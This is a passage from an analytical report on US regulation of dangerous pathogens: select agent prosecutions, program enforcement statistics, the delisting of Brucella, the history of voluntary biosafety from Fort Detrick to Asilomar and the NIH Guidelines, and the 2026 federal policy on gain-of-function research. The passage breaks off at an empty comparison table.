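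The prison terms are in 18 USC 175b, but for more than a decade its offence of unregistered possession left out some select agents. Congress had defined the agents by citing section numbers in the regulations, and nobody updated the statute when regulators renumbered their lists in 2005. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against William Gibbs, whom prosecutors had accused of possessing ricin, because the sections named in the statute no longer included ricin. They no longer included plague either. Congress corrected the numbers in 2019. The mismatch lasted so long and drew so little notice, which suggests that prosecutors seldom brought the charge or that few defendants contested it.

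### Three cases

The best-known prosecution of a plague researcher rested on laws other than the new select agent regulations. In January 2003 Thomas Butler of Texas Tech University reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 counts against him. That December a jury convicted him on 47 of them but acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials. Three of the convictions concerned plague, all for a parcel he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence or proper labelling. The other 44 were for financial offences, mostly involving payments for clinical research. He received a two-year prison sentence.

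The rules on possession took effect in February 2003, a few weeks after Butler raised the alarm, so prosecutors relied on older laws about exports, hazardous cargo and fraud. The case probably frightened other researchers, but it provides little evidence of how the government enforces the current rules.

The case of Texas A&M University shows what can happen when a laboratory breaks the rules. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a livestock disease that also infects people, after cleaning a chamber used for aerosol experiments. The university didn't report the infection until 2007, after a small campaign group called the Sunshine Project had requested its biosafety records. That June the CDC ordered the whole university to stop work with select agents. Inspectors then found other violations, including people who had worked with agents without approval. In February 2008 the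 university agreed to pay $1 million.

The stoppage may have hurt more than the money, since it halted the research of people who had no part in the failure. But the system had already worked badly, because the regulator depended on the university to report its own accident, and the university did not do so for more than a year. An outsider uncovered the accident through a records request.

In the most recent case, the FBI (2026) accused two researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of conspiracy to import merchandise contrary to law (18 USC 371 and 545) and of making false statements (18 USC 1001), in a criminal complaint dated 29 May. The two are Vincent Munster, who heads the virus ecology section at the NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, a BSL-4 site, and Claude Kwe, a research fellow in his section.

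*Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan on 2 June 2026, announces charges against two men. Customs officers had stopped them at Detroit airport in January as they returned from a monkeypox outbreak in the Republic of Congo. According to prosecutors, the men said that a black plastic case contained diagnostics and testing equipment, but it held 113 vials. The FBI had tested 20 of the vials by the date of the complaint. Seventeen contained deactivated monkeypox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained only human DNA. Both men face up to five years in prison and are presumed innocent.

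The tested samples were apparently harmless. Drew, in *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with ‘smuggling’ virus*, quotes court documents reporting that a set of the samples failed to propagate, so investigators assessed them as inactivated. Monkeypox virus is a select agent, but properly inactivated virus is not, which is probably why the complaint names no select agent offence. Prosecutors instead claim that the material needed permits and a declaration even when inactivated.

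A grand jury then indicted both men on 20 August for conspiracy and false statements, according to tdefender's *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S*, a newsletter article that also quotes harsh critics of the men.

Scientists and officials disagree about how serious this is. For *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them*, Houghton interviewed a dozen scientists who thought any offence was a paperwork matter and posed no threat to the public. An official from the health department's inspector general argued that deliberate concealment could have put people at risk. The scientists seem right so far, at least about the 20 vials the FBI had tested. But a customs officer can't tell dead virus from live by looking at a tube, so border controls depend on travellers honestly describing what they carry. If the two men lied, the offence matters for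 that reason, even if the virus could infect nobody.

### Compliance or leniency?

The Federal Select Agent Program reported no suspensions or revocations in 2024 and one referral for a fine. This could mean that laboratories follow the rules or that the programme lets violations go unpunished. The programme takes the first view, citing the small number of compliance issues in its annual report. That number is weak evidence because it depends on how thoroughly inspectors look and what they choose to count. The report gives totals for inspections and sanctions but not for the violations inspectors found.

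The 2025 figures are more informative. When inspectors find a violation that poses an immediate threat or points to a systemic failure, they send the entity an urgent notice without waiting for the final report. They sent two urgent notices that year, compared with 164 final reports. The same officials decide what counts as urgent, but they are unlikely to routinely overlook immediate dangers.

There are also innocent reasons to expect few sanctions. The programme inspects every entity before allowing it to start, so the worst applicants may never get a certificate. Laboratories that find the rules too burdensome can withdraw. Those that remain know that the programme can stop their research, and most would presumably rather repair an alarm than risk that.

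In a system that relies on self-reporting, it may even be sensible to treat laboratories that report mistakes leniently and punish those that hide them. If a university expected a fine every time it admitted to a missing vial, its staff would have a reason to correct the inventory quietly. Texas A&M roughly fits this pattern, since it concealed an infection and was penalized heavily. But the policy depends on the regulator's ability to discover concealment, and in that case the regulator needed outside help. Low sanction figures are therefore reasonable evidence that known problems get fixed, but much weaker evidence about unreported problems.

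Federal laboratories are harder to punish with fines, because a fine would largely move public money from one government account to another. The programme may refer a federal entity for investigation to the inspector general of the department that owns the laboratory. The weakness of fines matters because federal entities, though only 13% of those registered, account for 30% of the approvals for individual access and five of the eight entities with BSL-4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous material.

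The CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which regulate laboratories under the programme, also hold select agents in their own laboratories. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees. The two agencies have tried to reduce this conflict of interest, for example by having Agriculture Department inspectors lead visits to CDC laboratories.

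The programme can still suspend a federal registration, and a department can close its own laboratory, as the health department did when it halted work at Fort Detrick's Integrated Research Facility in 2025. Criminal law also applies to individual federal employees, as the cases of Munster and Kwe show. But prosecutors have to show what particular people did, so they are poorly placed to deal with a laboratory whose alarms, records and training have all slowly deteriorated. In a federal laboratory, preventing that decline falls mainly to inspectors, who can threaten to suspend the registration, and to managers, who would have to explain its loss.

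## What changed in laboratories once the select agent law applied?

A strict rule may change little if the people it binds were already doing what it requires. The best test of the select agent law would have been to apply it to half of a group of similar laboratories and compare the two halves ten years later, but nobody did this. Three rougher comparisons are possible: laboratories before and after the law, laboratories inside and outside the register, and laboratories handling an agent before and after that agent is removed from the list.

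All three comparisons have weaknesses. Comparing laboratories before and after the law mixes its effects with those of the government's heavy biodefence spending at the time. Comparing registered laboratories with others is also imperfect, because registered laboratories handle select agents on purpose while most others come across them by accident. Studying what happens when a duty is lifted gives the cleanest comparison, but regulators tend to lift duties for the agents that worry them least.

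### Collections destroyed

In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed its collection of anthrax cultures, which its scientists had built up over more than seventy years. The university consulted the FBI first, and other scientists later complained that the cultures might have helped investigators trace the spores in the anthrax letters. President Bush had not yet signed the USA PATRIOT Act, so no new law required the university to destroy them. Presumably it no longer wanted the attention or the cost of guarding the vials.

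In July 2002 federal prosecutors charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with unjustified possession of a select agent, one of the offences the PATRIOT Act had created. His professor had told him to clear out a freezer, and Foral had moved some old anthrax specimens to his own reference collection. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he took "clear out" to mean saving what was useful and destroying the rest. His dean defended him, recalling that the dean's own adviser had taught him never to discard a sample without a duplicate. Foral avoided a trial by agreeing to community service.

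The specimens posed no direct threat to health, though someone could have grown anthrax from them. A habit that supervisors had taught as good practice could now lead to prosecution, so other laboratories probably checked their freezers. Before 2003, most laboratories could destroy old stocks without telling anyone, so nobody knows how many did.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Some scientists feared that the new rules would drive researchers away. Morse cites Casadevall and Relman's argument that the policies might hinder work on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases concerned.

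Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such damage in the published literature. They counted papers and authors in research on anthrax and Ebola, traced which organisations published together, and compared the years before and after the laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

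There was little sign that scientists left the field in large numbers. After 2002, more researchers published on both pathogens studied, the number of papers a year rose, and new researchers kept entering the field. The networks of collaborating organisations grew, and the work did not become concentrated in a few centres.

The average cost of a paper rose steeply. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002, and only three afterwards. This raised the average cost per paper from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Ebola research fell from 14 papers per $1 million to six, according to Discover, while *Klebsiella* research showed no such change.

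The control rules out some explanations, such as a general rise in the cost of microbiology, but not the effect of increased funding. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* notes that the Bush administration increased funding for these pathogens at the same time as the laws added procedures. *Klebsiella* had no comparable surge. A surge of grants pays for buildings, equipment and training well before it produces papers, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without the laws.

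Scientists already handled Ebola in maximum-containment laboratories that tightly controlled entry, so the law should have added less to their costs than to those of anthrax laboratories. The difference between the figures for the two pathogens fits this, but it is weak evidence because it also fits the simpler explanation that anthrax research attracted more of the new money after the 2001 letters.

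The study is therefore better evidence that the field survived than of what the rules cost. Even the evidence of survival calls for some caution, since generous funding could have hidden a deterrent effect. Dias and colleagues measured publications, so their results don't show whether the laboratories became safer.

### A shrinking register

The law changed what the government knew about laboratories. About 120 facilities had registered by 1999, when the rules covered only transfers. By 2015, when they also covered possession and use, 291 were registered. New laboratories account for some of the increase, but the CDC must have been unaware of many of the others under the older rule.

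The number of registered entities has fallen by about a fifth since 2015, to 230. Almost all of the decline was among entities that deal mainly with the CDC, whose number fell from 251 to 193, while the number led by the Department of Agriculture fell from 40 to 37. Approved transfers fell faster, from 463 in 2015 to 231 in 2024.

It is unclear how many of the 105 withdrawals over the decade were due to the burden of the rules. The Federal Select Agent Program gives a reason only for the three in 2024. The two companies and one academic institution that withdrew that year all said they no longer needed to hold select agents, but a company that dropped an agent because the research wasn't worth the paperwork could truthfully say the same.

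Other causes are also plausible. Funding priorities change, scientists retire, and researchers can switch to the weakened strains that the rules exclude. The law's effect is also hard to isolate because these figures begin twelve years after the main duties took effect, and there is no matching series from before the law. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced the first report in the series, covering 2015, after an internal review and a federal committee had recommended changes.

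### Releases inside and outside the register

The programme lists 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts for 2024. Registered entities reported 83 of the releases, and unregistered laboratories reported 190. The unregistered laboratories provided monitoring, tests or preventive treatment to 876 people and the registered entities to 69, and nobody fell ill.

The causes explain most of this gap. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) breaks down the 158 releases of 2020, when 89 came from unregistered laboratories and 69 from registered ones:

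| Cause of release in 2020 | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 8 | 84 |
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 19 | 0 |
| Spill | 16 | 1 |
| Failure of protective clothing or respirator | 13 | 0 |
| Needlestick or similar injury | 12 | 1 |
| Departure from procedure, policy or training | 2 | 3 |
| Other, such as an animal bite or failed decontamination | 5 | 0 |

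Six of the registered reports gave two causes, so that column adds up to more than 69.

Registered laboratories seldom worked with select agents in the open, but this may be because they knew what they were handling rather than because they were registered. The typical unregistered case is probably a hospital technician who opens a patient's culture on the bench without knowing what is in it. By the time the test comes back positive for, say, *Brucella*, several colleagues have already been in the room. The technician might also have used a cabinet had they known what the culture contained.

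A fairer comparison would involve people who knowingly work with a dangerous pathogen that is not on the list. Work with hantaviruses, rodent-borne viruses that can kill people, is close to such a case. In 2020 the CDC asked whether it should list four of them, and its *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) summarises the replies. Opponents argued that no laboratory infections with these viruses had been documented since laboratories adopted high-containment practices, which were BSL-3 for two of them and BSL-4 for animal work with the other two. The CDC decided not to propose listing them.

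The opponents had an interest in avoiding more regulation, and funders may have required some of the precautions. But if the opponents were right, laboratories kept up expensive containment for these viruses even though the select agent rules did not require it.

### What the safety record can prove

The programme reports that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. Workers have fallen ill, however, as in the brucellosis case at Texas A&M.

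If about 9,000 people had access to select agents in each of the 21 years to the end of 2024, they accumulated roughly 190,000 person-years without a death. If the true risk of death were 1.6 per 100,000 people a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no deaths over that period. The risk is therefore probably below that rate, which is low by the standards of most jobs. Crediting the law would require evidence that the risk was higher before 2003, when no federal register existed to count the people exposed to it.

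The count also depends on which work the law covers. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the regulations exclude. His death does not contradict the programme's claim of a clean record for regulated work, but it shows that the record does not extend to all plague research.

The release figures are even harder to interpret because laboratories report their own accidents. Registered entities reported 69 releases in 2020 and 83 in 2024. Accidents may have become more common, or staff may have become more willing to report them or better at recognising what they had to report. The pandemic may also have lowered the 2020 figure by reducing ordinary laboratory work.

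The release counts also lack a good denominator. Dividing 83 releases by 230 entities gives 36 per hundred entities, but an entity may be a small company or a large federal campus. Hours worked or procedures performed would be better denominators, but the programme publishes neither.

The problem is worse for unregistered laboratories. They made roughly 360 of the 1,484 identifications of select agents in 2024, which works out to about one release for every two identifications. That ratio means very little, because hospitals often send suspicious cultures to a public health laboratory for identification, so the exposure and the identification can occur at different institutions.

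The figures on loss and theft mostly reflect record-keeping. Of the 13 losses in 2020, nine were samples that staff had destroyed by mistake and four were accounting errors. The FBI found no crime in any of them. Before the law required inventories, a laboratory might never have noticed such discrepancies. The absence of recorded thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because counting vials can miss the theft of a living culture.

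Canada has a better system for tracking laboratory exposures. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires licensed laboratories to report them, and the licences cover a much wider range of human pathogens than the American list. The Public Health Agency of Canada publishes the number of exposure incidents per hundred active licences, so it can follow the rate over time and compare hospitals with universities without mistaking growth in the number of laboratories for a decline in safety.

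Canada's rates also have limits. A licence may cover one room or many, and laboratories still report on themselves. National reporting began with the regulations in December 2015, so there is no earlier Canadian rate for comparison. Researchers can use the Canadian figures, unlike the American ones, to tell whether safety is improving under the law, but not how safe laboratories would have been without it.

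### Agents nobody knew they had

Some laboratories were unregistered because they didn't know they held select agents. Since 2003 the programme has received at least 100 reports from institutions that discovered a select agent they were not registered to possess. CDC says many of the samples came from studies by staff who had left without handing them over. Others were labelled with obsolete names, or sat in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the regulations existed. In the best-known case, government scientists clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus in 2014 found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

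These finds result from the same habit that got Foral into trouble. A scientist keeps everything, then retires, and thirty years later someone opens the freezer. The law can require an institution to register what it has, but people can't register samples they have forgotten. A hundred finds in about two decades is a minimum, because it excludes whatever is still in the freezers and whatever people found and quietly destroyed.

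The finds are some evidence that the law affects behaviour. These institutions reported unregistered possession even though it can bring penalties and the regulations did not then spell out a separate duty to report a discovery.

The CDC proposed such a duty in January 2024, along with a form. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, a Federal Register notice of 8 September 2026 opened a new round of comment on the form, which runs until 9 November. The new APHIS/CDC Form 6 would replace Form 3 for reporting finds. The programme designed Form 3 for thefts, losses and releases. The notice repeats the figure of at least 100 from the 2024 proposal, so it does not show whether finds are becoming rarer.

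In the same notice, the CDC estimates that respondents will spend 8,919 hours a year meeting all the programme's information requirements, including an increase of 5,416 hours that partly corrects earlier underestimates. Spread over 230 entities, that is about 39 hours each. If this is even roughly right, form-filling cannot explain a fivefold rise in the cost of an anthrax paper. Guards, alarms, building work and months of waiting for approval might explain more of it, as might the surge in funding. The CDC may also still be underestimating the hours.

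### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has criticised the programme's lack of independence and the way it collects information. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had for years sent out anthrax samples that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. Some of the spores were alive, and shipments had gone to nearly 200 laboratories. Dugway was registered with the programme and had the required vetting, locks and inventories, but its method for killing spores did not reliably work.

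The following year GAO examined how often laboratories had failed to inactivate select agents. The programme had identified ten incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found eleven more. GAO attributed the gap partly to reporting forms that had no question about inactivation. So the regulator could not necessarily tell from a laboratory's report what had gone wrong.

The programme responded by tightening the regulations. Since 2017 laboratories have had to validate their inactivation methods and keep certificates for the material they treat. In its 2024 proposal, the CDC also asked that the validation data come from the laboratory's own tests and that a certificate accompany every transfer, even within the same institution. These rules directly concern laboratory technique and probably did change it, but only after a conspicuous failure inside the system.

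In 2017 GAO added that the programme might not be aiming its inspections at the riskiest activities, because it had never formally assessed which those were. Both departments accepted GAO's recommendations. Most inspections in 2024 were verification visits, which address GAO's concern only partly at best, because they target likely compliance problems rather than the riskiest activities. Such a visit might target an out-of-date inventory, but a faulty method for killing anthrax could go unnoticed for years and do far more harm.

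The health department's inspector general found that entities generally met the requirement to inspect themselves each year, but said the CDC should explain more clearly what those inspections must cover. The select agent programme issued a policy on this in 2019, and in 2024 the CDC proposed adding it to the regulations.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released on 1 October 2026, calls for action on the biosecurity risks that arise when federal agencies donate, sell or otherwise dispose of surplus laboratory equipment.

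### After *Brucella* left the list

The revised select agent list that took effect on 16 January 2025 dropped three species of *Brucella*: *B. abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis*. These had been the agents that entities most often registered with the CDC, so the change affected a large share of regulated laboratories.

In its proposal the CDC argued that brucellosis is usually mild and treatable, kills only 1 to 2 per cent of people who go untreated, and does not spread between people through casual contact. Of the 335 comments the CDC had received in 2020, 286 supported removing *B. abortus* from the list to make research on livestock vaccines and diagnostics easier, and only four asked it to keep all three *Brucella* species. The supporters of removal evidently believed that the rules were holding research back, although so many similar comments may reflect an organised campaign.

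Opponents of delisting *Brucella* pointed out that a small dose can infect someone and that it spreads easily in a laboratory. One said that it caused more of the laboratory infections that clinical laboratories report to public health laboratories than anything else, and predicted that hospitals would stop reporting exposures once it was off the list. The CDC agreed about the small dose but considered the illness too mild and too treatable to justify keeping the species listed. It added that clinical laboratories without sufficient precautions would still be exposed whether or not the species were listed.

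*Brucella* accounted for 240 of the identifications reported to the CDC in 2024, or about one in six. From 2025 onwards, the number of releases in the programme's statistics could fall sharply simply because *Brucella* exposures no longer count. The register may shrink for the same reason, even if no laboratory has become safer or more reluctant to do research.

In principle, the delisting of *Brucella* is the best available test of what the law contributes. A laboratory that worked with the bacteria in December 2024 could continue the same experiments in February 2025 without FBI checks, federal transfer approvals or a select agent inventory. If it kept using its cabinets and respirators but stopped keeping the inventory, that would be good evidence of which precautions depended on the law.

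Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet. It would have to exclude laboratories that also hold other select agents, because they remain registered and would probably keep one routine for everything. It would also have to account for money already spent. A university is unlikely to remove a ventilation system it has just installed, so the system might stay in place for a decade even if the law was the only reason for building it. A better test would be whether the university pays to replace the system when it wears out.

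The basic precautions may well last, because the CDC/NIH manual still recommends BSL-3 for *Brucella* cultures, funders can still require it, and workers still want to avoid infection. Doctors in most of the country must also report human cases to health authorities, so a cluster of infections among laboratory staff could still be detected, though exposures that make nobody ill would be much easier to miss.

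### Custody, vetting and technique

The case for the law's influence is strongest for registration, vetting and custody, because these changes followed the legal duties closely and laboratories had little reason of their own to make them. The government had never learned through a voluntary system who possessed these pathogens. A university could not, on its own initiative, have the FBI search its records for restricted persons. A buyer like Larry Wayne Harris would now need a registration and federal permission before a supplier could lawfully send him plague bacteria.

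The select agent law was not the only cause of these changes. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies that work with select agents added their own, more stringent programmes for safety, security and accountability. It may be impossible to tell whether a military laboratory keeps a strict inventory because of the select agent rules or because of a Defense Department directive. Scientists must follow both, though, so this weakens the case for the select agent law in particular more than the case for compulsion in general.

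There is much less evidence that the law changed engineering and everyday technique. Cabinets, controlled airflow and biosafety levels all predate the law by decades, and the hantavirus laboratories apparently use them without being on the register. Where these things improved after 2002, the biodefence money that paid for new high-containment buildings explains the improvement at least as well as the law does.

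The law has probably made laboratories check their equipment more regularly. Under a 2014 policy, registered BSL-3 laboratories must verify every year that their containment works, including the inward airflow and decontamination systems. In 2024, CDC proposed making this an explicit regulation and expected little extra burden because laboratories were already doing it. Their compliance is weak evidence of voluntary practice, since the programme already interpreted a binding rule as requiring these checks.

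The same proposal would require laboratories to plan for failures in the systems that treat their liquid waste. The CDC cited an accident in Britain in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus reached farms through damaged drains at a high-containment laboratory. The American regulations had required procedures "sufficient to contain" an agent for years before anyone proposed a specific rule about the pipes, and the law on such technical matters has tended to follow engineering practice and accidents.

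The law's largest effect on safety may have been to reduce the number of places that hold these agents, since a laboratory that destroys its plague cultures can't spill them. But it's unclear whether the law caused Iowa State's decision in 2001 or the withdrawals since 2015, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

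## What keeps laboratories contained where no statute applies?

Select agent law leaves out much high-containment work, such as research on tuberculosis and hantaviruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes American oversight as a mix of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. It finds no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, and treats the Select Agent Program as only a partial exception.

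General laws still apply. For example, in its *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements*, NIH reminds grantees of federal workplace standards on bloodborne pathogens and hazardous chemicals. But those standards protect employees and do little for people living nearby. For most other precautions, laboratories rely on professional habit and the terms of their grants.

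### Wedum's safety programme

Arnold Wedum, the physician who directed safety at Fort Detrick, had to explain why careful laboratory workers kept getting infected. In 1951 Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike published the results of a questionnaire they had sent to about 5,000 American laboratories. The laboratories reported 1,342 infections, only 16% of which followed a recorded accident such as a spill or a needle prick. Wedum's staff sampled the air during ordinary tasks and found a likely explanation for many of the rest. Blending a culture, blowing the last drop out of a pipette or opening a centrifuge tube released droplets too small to see, so a worker who followed the accepted practice of the day could still breathe in the organism.

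Wedum's programme moved such tasks into cabinets, vaccinated staff where a vaccine existed, and investigated infections. Fort Detrick still recorded 456 infections and three deaths between 1943 and 1969, or about 17 infections a year.

Fort Detrick's staff followed the safety rules partly because the army told them to, but the civilian laboratories that copied those rules had no such orders. In April 1955, 14 people from the army's three biological warfare sites met at the base to discuss safety. The early conferences required security clearance, but the organisers added unclassified sessions in 1957, and by 1966 universities, hospitals and private companies were sending people too. In 1984 the participants formed a professional body, the American Biological Safety Association.

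This spread is better evidence for voluntary practice than the cabinet's invention is, because nobody could order a hospital to attend. The government did pay for the research, though. A hospital would hardly have funded years of aerosol experiments to protect its own technicians, but adopting the results was fairly cheap once the army had done the experiments.

### The pause of 1974

Scientists went further in 1974 and stopped some experiments altogether. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1974 new methods had made such work much easier. That July Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

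- giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria

The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause until they met to discuss it at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

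Several things made the pause easier to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main plasmids (small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria), asked for assurances about its use before sending it out, so colleagues who wanted it had a reason to cooperate. Little commercial money was at stake yet. The pause also covered only some experiments, and researchers expected a meeting to reconsider it within a year.

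About 140 scientists attended Asilomar, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed to replace most of the pause with graded containment, so that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories. They also adopted biological containment, using bacteria so weakened that they would probably die outside the laboratory. The participants continued to defer a few experiments because they thought no available containment was good enough.

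At Asilomar, scientists restrained themselves before anyone had been hurt. The meeting also let them resume most of the work on terms they had largely written. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

### Self-protection and its limits

An institution that causes an outbreak may have to pay damages and may lose staff, students, donors and the goodwill of its neighbours. On the last evening of the Asilomar conference, lawyers discussed employers' duties and the negligence suits that might follow if a recombinant organism made someone ill. By several accounts, this alarmed scientists who had spent days arguing over small biological risks.

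Self-protection works less well when an organism spreads easily from person to person. A technician who skips a precaution then bears only a small part of the possible harm, and at the end of a long day is unlikely to care as much about the harm to others.

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and had no part in its research. The laboratory was due to close at the end of that year, and its staff had been hurrying to finish their experiments. The authorities prosecuted the university under a general workplace safety law, but the magistrates acquitted it because nobody could prove how the virus had reached her.

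The acquittal shows why fear of liability is a weak substitute for rules. A victim has to trace an infection to a particular laboratory, which is hard even when the laboratory is in the same building. Larger damages also add no deterrence once they exceed what an institution can pay, so a university that would be ruined by an outbreak of a thousand cases faces no greater financial penalty for causing a pandemic.

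Professional norms can also weaken inside an institution. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites research by Basbug and colleagues showing that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements. A biosafety officer with no outside rule to point to has to persuade a professor whose grants may help pay the officer's salary.

### The NIH Guidelines and the companies they did not bind

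The NIH turned Asilomar's conclusions into a funding condition in June 1976, when it issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which resemble today's biosafety levels, and banned some experiments. Institutions had to set up a committee, now called an Institutional Biosafety Committee, to review the work.

If an institution receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research there, whoever pays for it. Some universities choose to extend the same review further. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety* also requires biosafety committee review for work with infectious agents and other hazardous biological material.

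The early record of enforcement is mixed. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified while cloning the rat insulin gene. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the main consequence was an awkward Senate hearing. In 1980, without the required approval, Martin Cline of UCLA gave patients in Israel and Italy cells carrying recombinant DNA. The NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he gave up his post as head of a division.

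The Guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money, but the main drug and biotechnology companies said they would follow them, and many did, for several reasons. Congress was considering more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and by complying visibly, companies could argue more easily that no law was necessary. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court might well treat the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also hired from universities and collaborated with them, so their scientists already followed the Guidelines. In 1980 the NIH created a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their work for review, with some protection for trade secrets.

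Congress passed none of the bills. From 1978 onwards, the NIH repeatedly relaxed the Guidelines as experience suggested that most recombinant work was less dangerous than people had feared. The companies' promise therefore became easier to keep every year, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted strict rules for decades.

### Cambridge makes the Guidelines law

The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were less willing to rely on promises. In June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory there. The city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 recombinant work and later extended it. Harvard and MIT complied. The city then set up a review board of residents, including a nun and a heating-oil dealer, to decide whether the research should go ahead.

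The board decided that the research should be allowed, with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it. The ordinance also banned P4 work, required laboratories to monitor workers' health, and created a city biohazards committee to oversee the laboratories. It was the first law of its kind in the United States.

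Within eight months, the ordinance turned advice that scientists had written for themselves into binding law, without requiring them to agree on new technical standards. It also covered private companies inside the city limits, which closed a gap.

Some work did go elsewhere. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its experiment to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, the British government's biological defence site, because the work then required P4 containment. But the industry as a whole stayed. Biogen opened in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the largest centres of biotechnology in the world. A clear local law evidently did not outweigh companies' strong reasons to be near Harvard and MIT.

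### The ban on funding dangerous experiments

The latest federal attempt to control risky experiments also works through funding. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to infect another species. Debate over this research became heated in 2011, when Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka separately made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The government issued a series of policies, the most recent of which, from 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

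The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines in two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
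- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy uses no list of pathogens. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or people of concern working abroad. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves one of these countries, institutions or people.

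Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can still receive federal money after the following steps:

1. The lead scientist assesses the proposal and attests to the result in writing.
2. If the work may qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
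3. If a federal agency wants to fund the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. An independent review body, which serves all the agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If funded work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work raised no concern. The audits partly address a weakness of self-reporting, because a scientist who reported no concern might otherwise never be reviewed.

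An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's summary, adds that false certifications could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple its losses. A large research university can receive several hundred million dollars a year from the NIH, so losing that money for five years would cost it far more than the fines in the select agent statutes.

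The penalty has almost no effect on an institution with no federal funding. The new policy only "strongly encourages" such an institution to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal funds and contracts. NIH used the same phrase for work without federal funding under the 2024 policy, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. The new policy's first footnote says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all US entities from conducting or funding such research.

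Private money spent at a federally funded university falls in between.

| Where the work takes place | NIH Guidelines, for recombinant or synthetic DNA | July 2026 policy, for dangerous gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
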